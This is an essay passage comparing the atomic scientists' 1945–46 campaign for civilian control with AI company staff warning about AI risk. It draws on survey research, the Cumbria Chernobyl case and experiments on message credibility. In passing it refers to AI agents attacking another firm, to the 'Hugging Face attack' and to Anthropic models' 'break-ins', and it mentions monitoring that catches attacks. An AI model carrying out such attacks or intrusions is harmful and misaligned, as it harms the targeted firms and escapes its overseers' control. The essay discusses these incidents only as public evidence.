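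In his foreword to the *Smyth Report* (Groves and Smyth, 1945), Groves explained that security prevented anyone from telling the full story of the atomic bomb project, but that its administrative history and basic science could be public. He also warned that people who disclosed more without permission could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The report therefore gave scientists a list of subjects they could safely discuss and a reason not to go beyond it. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls this balance between openness and secrecy "a very delicate game".

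Like a system card, the Smyth Report gave outsiders real technical information selected by its publisher. It came out after the government had used both bombs, too late to inform the most important decision. Smyth thought citizens should take part in the remaining decisions, which he described as "political and social questions" in a passage quoted by the University of Utah. But his readers did not learn until 1946 that some of the project's scientists had argued against bombing Japan without warning.

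### The scientists' campaign

The scientists' chance to influence policy came in October 1945, when Truman asked Congress to quickly pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* reports that Groves testified for it, and that three of the project's most famous physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, found it acceptable. Many of their less famous colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, opposed it because they objected to military influence and wanted to exchange research freely again now that the war was over.

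Manhattan Project scientists formed associations at each site, which united in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. It had about 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. Members gave public lectures, wrote articles and explained nuclear physics to legislators. Rabinowitch edited a new magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and scientists contributed to a book for the public called *One World or None*. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

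The House committee began to revise the bill after many protests, and Truman withdrew his support. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* describes how Groves opposed McMahon's bill because he thought it gave too little weight to security and the military. Truman signed an amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946.

| What many of the scientists wanted | What happened |
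|---|---|
| A demonstration before any attack on a city | The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without one |
| Civilian control of atomic energy | Five civilian commissioners took over in January 1947, with a military committee to advise them |
| Free exchange of research | The Act kept information about weapons and their materials secret unless the commission released it |
| International control | Countries reached no agreement, and an arms race followed |

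The scientists deserve some of the credit for civilian control, but how much is unclear. *Our History*, published by the Federation's successor, FAS, calls the group "instrumental" in passing the Act, but organisations tend to write favourably about themselves. Congress also had no earlier policy on atomic energy to defend, and Americans had long distrusted military power in peacetime. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, another copy of a Wikipedia article, points out that the May-Johnson bill provided for civilian control too. The public debate had reduced a complicated disagreement to soldiers against civilians, which probably made it easier to win support.

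### How AI staff are in a different position

After Hiroshima, the scientists did not have to convince anyone that the bomb worked. AI company employees who warn of extinction describe something that has not happened, and the nearest public evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face, is far less serious. The Franck Report is in this respect a better comparison than the lectures, because it also warned about a weapon nobody had used. It failed even though officials had access to all the secret evidence.

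The atomic scientists had also worked for one government, so a single American law could cover the whole field in their country. If staff at one AI company persuade it to stop, its competitors can continue. Fear of a German bomb had made the atomic scientists hurry, but they had no rival company at home and no shares that would lose value. After the war, many could return to universities and speak from there. They did face a harsher legal threat than AI staff do, because someone who revealed too much about the bomb could go to prison.

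Their most successful campaign also had a narrow goal. They wanted Congress to reject one bill and pass a better one. The AI employees who signed the letter of July 2026 instead asked the government to help develop tools that might be necessary later. A legislator could grant that request in many ways, some of which would change very little.

Generalizing from the atomic scientists' success would be rash. The historian Donald Strickland, quoted by the American Physical Society, thought that American scientists had never before clashed with politicians on such a scale, and that scientists in other countries may never have kept up such a political campaign.

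### Does knowing more change people's opinions?

The atomic scientists assumed that people who understood the bomb would want to control it. Their lectures came close to what later researchers called the deficit model, the idea that people resist a technology because they don't understand it, so teaching them the science will bring their opinions closer to the experts'.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, examined whether people who know more about science view it more favourably. They reanalysed 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries over about 15 years from 1989. The surveys included quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves (they use light), and attitude questions, such as whether modern science does more harm than good. The researchers calculated how strongly knowledge predicted attitudes among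 people of the same age, sex and education, then combined 499 of these estimates.

The average was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship between knowledge and attitudes and 1 means an extremely strong one. If knowledge and attitudes both follow a bell curve, someone who scores higher than 84% of people on the quiz would typically be more favourable to science than about 53% of the population, compared with 50% for someone who scores exactly in the middle.

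The result depended on the subject. General science knowledge predicted attitudes to science as a whole somewhat better, at 0.14, but barely predicted attitudes to genetically modified food. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted those attitudes better, at about 0.07. Knowledge relevant to the subject therefore seems to predict attitudes better than general knowledge does, though both are weak predictors.

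The relationship is small but common. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive relationship in all but one of 144 countries. Neither study shows that teaching people science makes them like it, because people who already like science may learn more about it.

These studies may not fully apply to AI. Researchers measured whether informed people were more favourable to science, while many AI insiders hope that informed people will become more worried. A fact about lasers is also unlikely to change anyone's plans, whereas news that a company's AI agents attacked another firm might. The surveys give good reason to doubt that teaching the public how AI works would persuade them to share the insiders' view, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of disclosing an incident.

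### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

A British case suggests that people may have good reasons not to believe an expert's explanation. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) reports interviews with sheep farmers there about the scientists who advised them.

Officials first said the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June they banned the sale and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, but assured farmers it would last only about three weeks. They then extended the ban indefinitely, and 150 farms in Cumbria were still under restrictions years later.

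The scientists had studied the wrong soil. In clay soils, caesium binds to the clay and plants cannot take it up, so sheep should eat it only once. In the acid peat of Cumbria's hills, caesium stays unbound, so grass kept taking it up through its roots and sheep kept eating it. The mistake took about two years to become clear.

The farmers did not know the chemistry either, but they knew about sheep. Scientists advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but the lambs would have stripped the little there was within days. To test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite on the ground would keep caesium out of the sheep, scientists also fenced the animals into small plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the hills would lose condition in a pen and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

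Some farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site. The scientists said the ratio of two caesium isotopes in the samples matched fallout from Chernobyl instead, which seemed to be strong evidence. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old contamination contains relatively little of it. Typical material from Sellafield had about ten parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about two to one.

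When Wynne asked farmers why they did not accept this, many talked about a 1957 fire at Sellafield. They were explaining why they no longer trusted the authorities, who had kept much about that fire secret. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been partly right, though more because they knew how the authorities had behaved than because they had better measurements.

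The scientists lost more trust when they sounded certain, turned out to be wrong and didn't admit it. "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" a farmers' representative told the researchers.

The study covered one community with unusual reasons for suspicion, and interviews cannot show how much trust a more modest statement would have saved. In *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education reviewer called the results of later studies modelled on this one "hardly surprising". The case still shows how an explanation can fail even when the audience understands it.

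AI companies can make both mistakes the scientists made in Cumbria. In July 2026, Anthropic was too sure about what its models had believed during their break-ins, though it publicly corrected itself six weeks later. An engineer who predicts that AI will soon do most of a nurse's work may know very little about hospital wards, despite knowing the model well. A company that wants people to trust such forecasts could start by consulting nurses.

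### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how uncertainty about a technology can be lower among people at a middle distance from it than among those who build it or those who know little about it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern in work that included a study of nuclear missile guidance systems.

The makers of a guidance system have doubts about it because they know which tests failed and which assumptions might be wrong. An officer whose career depends on the missile sees only the finished figures and has fewer doubts. Someone who distrusts the whole programme, or prefers a rival technology, has the most doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips into the trough for the committed users and rises again for the critics. One critic, Barry Goldwater, favoured bomber aircraft and made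 the missiles' unproven accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

After the makers' doubts about missile accuracy became public, people still disagreed about what to do. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people used the uncertainty to argue for bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for putting larger warheads on missiles. Politicians could likewise cite AI researchers' doubts to support a pause, more safety funding or a faster race against China.

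At first sight, AI fits the pattern, with worried builders, confident experts a little further away, and a wary public. Marks wrote that more senior staff at AI companies tend to be more concerned, and Anthropic's head of alignment science admitted that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. The conference speakers and authors in Pew's survey, most of whom don't work for AI companies, were much more optimistic than the public.

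But the pattern is about confidence that a technology works as its makers claim. Many worried AI staff are very confident that their models will become more powerful, and doubt only that anyone can control them. This is rather different from a missile engineer's fear that the missile might miss. The three groups also answered different questions, and Marks's remark is an impression rather than a survey result.

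Seniority is also a poor measure of closeness to the work. A chief executive may spend less time with a model than a junior engineer who reads its transcripts all day. And senior staff may already have been more worried when they joined.

Knowledge of the particular danger may explain more than distance does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell broadly into two camps: those who saw AI as a tool people can control, and those who saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek things like money or computing power because these help with almost any goal. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Studying these ideas might make them more worried, or perhaps only people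 who are already worried study them.

To test the certainty trough properly, researchers would ask engineers, managers, sales staff, business customers and members of the public the same questions about what AI can do and whether people can control it. Nobody appears to have published such a survey, so the trough remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of senior staff's concern.

### Who persuades the public about AI?

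No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the effects of the same warning about AI when it comes from a company leader, an employee or an academic. The evidence on these speakers comes from surveys about trust, and experiments on persuasion have tested other things.

The closest experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), compared scientists with journalists. The researchers recruited 2,142 people to represent the US population and published their analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read a short text about AI's benefits for the environment, one about its harms, or nothing. Each text came either from a scientist or from a news outlet reporting on scientists' work. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The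 group that read nothing averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far the texts shifted ratings from that average.

| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

The content had a large effect and the messenger almost none. Of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger affected only people's preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance. Participants who read any of the texts also felt less informed about AI and the environment than those who read nothing, by about four to five points out of 100. This may be because learning a little showed them how much they had not considered.

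Messengers may still matter. Scientists and journalists reporting on science are fairly similar sources, and neither has a product to sell or an employer to defy. The subject was electricity use, which few people connect with a speaker's motives. Each group had only about 430 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Other recent studies also suggest that content matters. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human-like terms had a negligible immediate effect on readers' opinions, while a text about AI's risks did change them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about human extinction did worst in every demographic group.

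Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. It recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to the Hugging Face attack, and only then to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure how well this would work on the whole population. In September, Coxon instead went straight to extinction, and his posts had about 150 million views, though a message that attracts that much attention may not be the one that persuades most people to act.

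A long conversation may have more effect than a short text. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI. Among 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less.

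That is a large change for one evening. But these people had chosen to attend, and their starting estimate was already ten times the 5% that machine learning researchers typically gave in the AI Impacts survey. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers surveyed people straight after the event, so nobody knows whether their estimates were still around 70% a month later.

Surveys show clear differences in whom people say they trust. After Coxon resigned, pollsters found very low trust in AI company leaders. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody. CARMA, a media analysis firm, found that chief executives made up almost half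 of the commentators in coverage of AI, although they were among the least trusted sources.

Being a scientist does not guarantee trust either. *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes University of Pennsylvania surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which Americans viewed AI scientists with more suspicion than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. The surveys cannot show whether an AI researcher who warns about those consequences would gain trust by admitting the problem or lose it by confirming that the field is dangerous.

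Independent checks may do more for a company's credibility than a better spokesperson. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, cites research from several industries in which audited claims seemed more credible than self-reported ones. An engineer who says "our monitoring caught 90% of the attacks" would have a stronger case if an outside group had run the attacks.

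The choice of messenger affects how many people hear a message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that one AI safety organisation's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total since the start of 2025, while a single paid collaboration with a creator had received 1.6 million. Those viewers may have listened because they already liked the creator, but the view count doesn't show whether any of them changed their minds.

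The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give four groups the same warning about AI, each attributed to a different speaker: a chief executive, a current employee, a former employee or a university scientist. A fifth group would read something unrelated. The researchers could measure trust and opinions, then measure them again a month later. To reliably detect a small difference between two speakers, a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all. That is nearly four times as many as Brodeur and colleagues recruited, but the study would cost very little compared with training an AI model.
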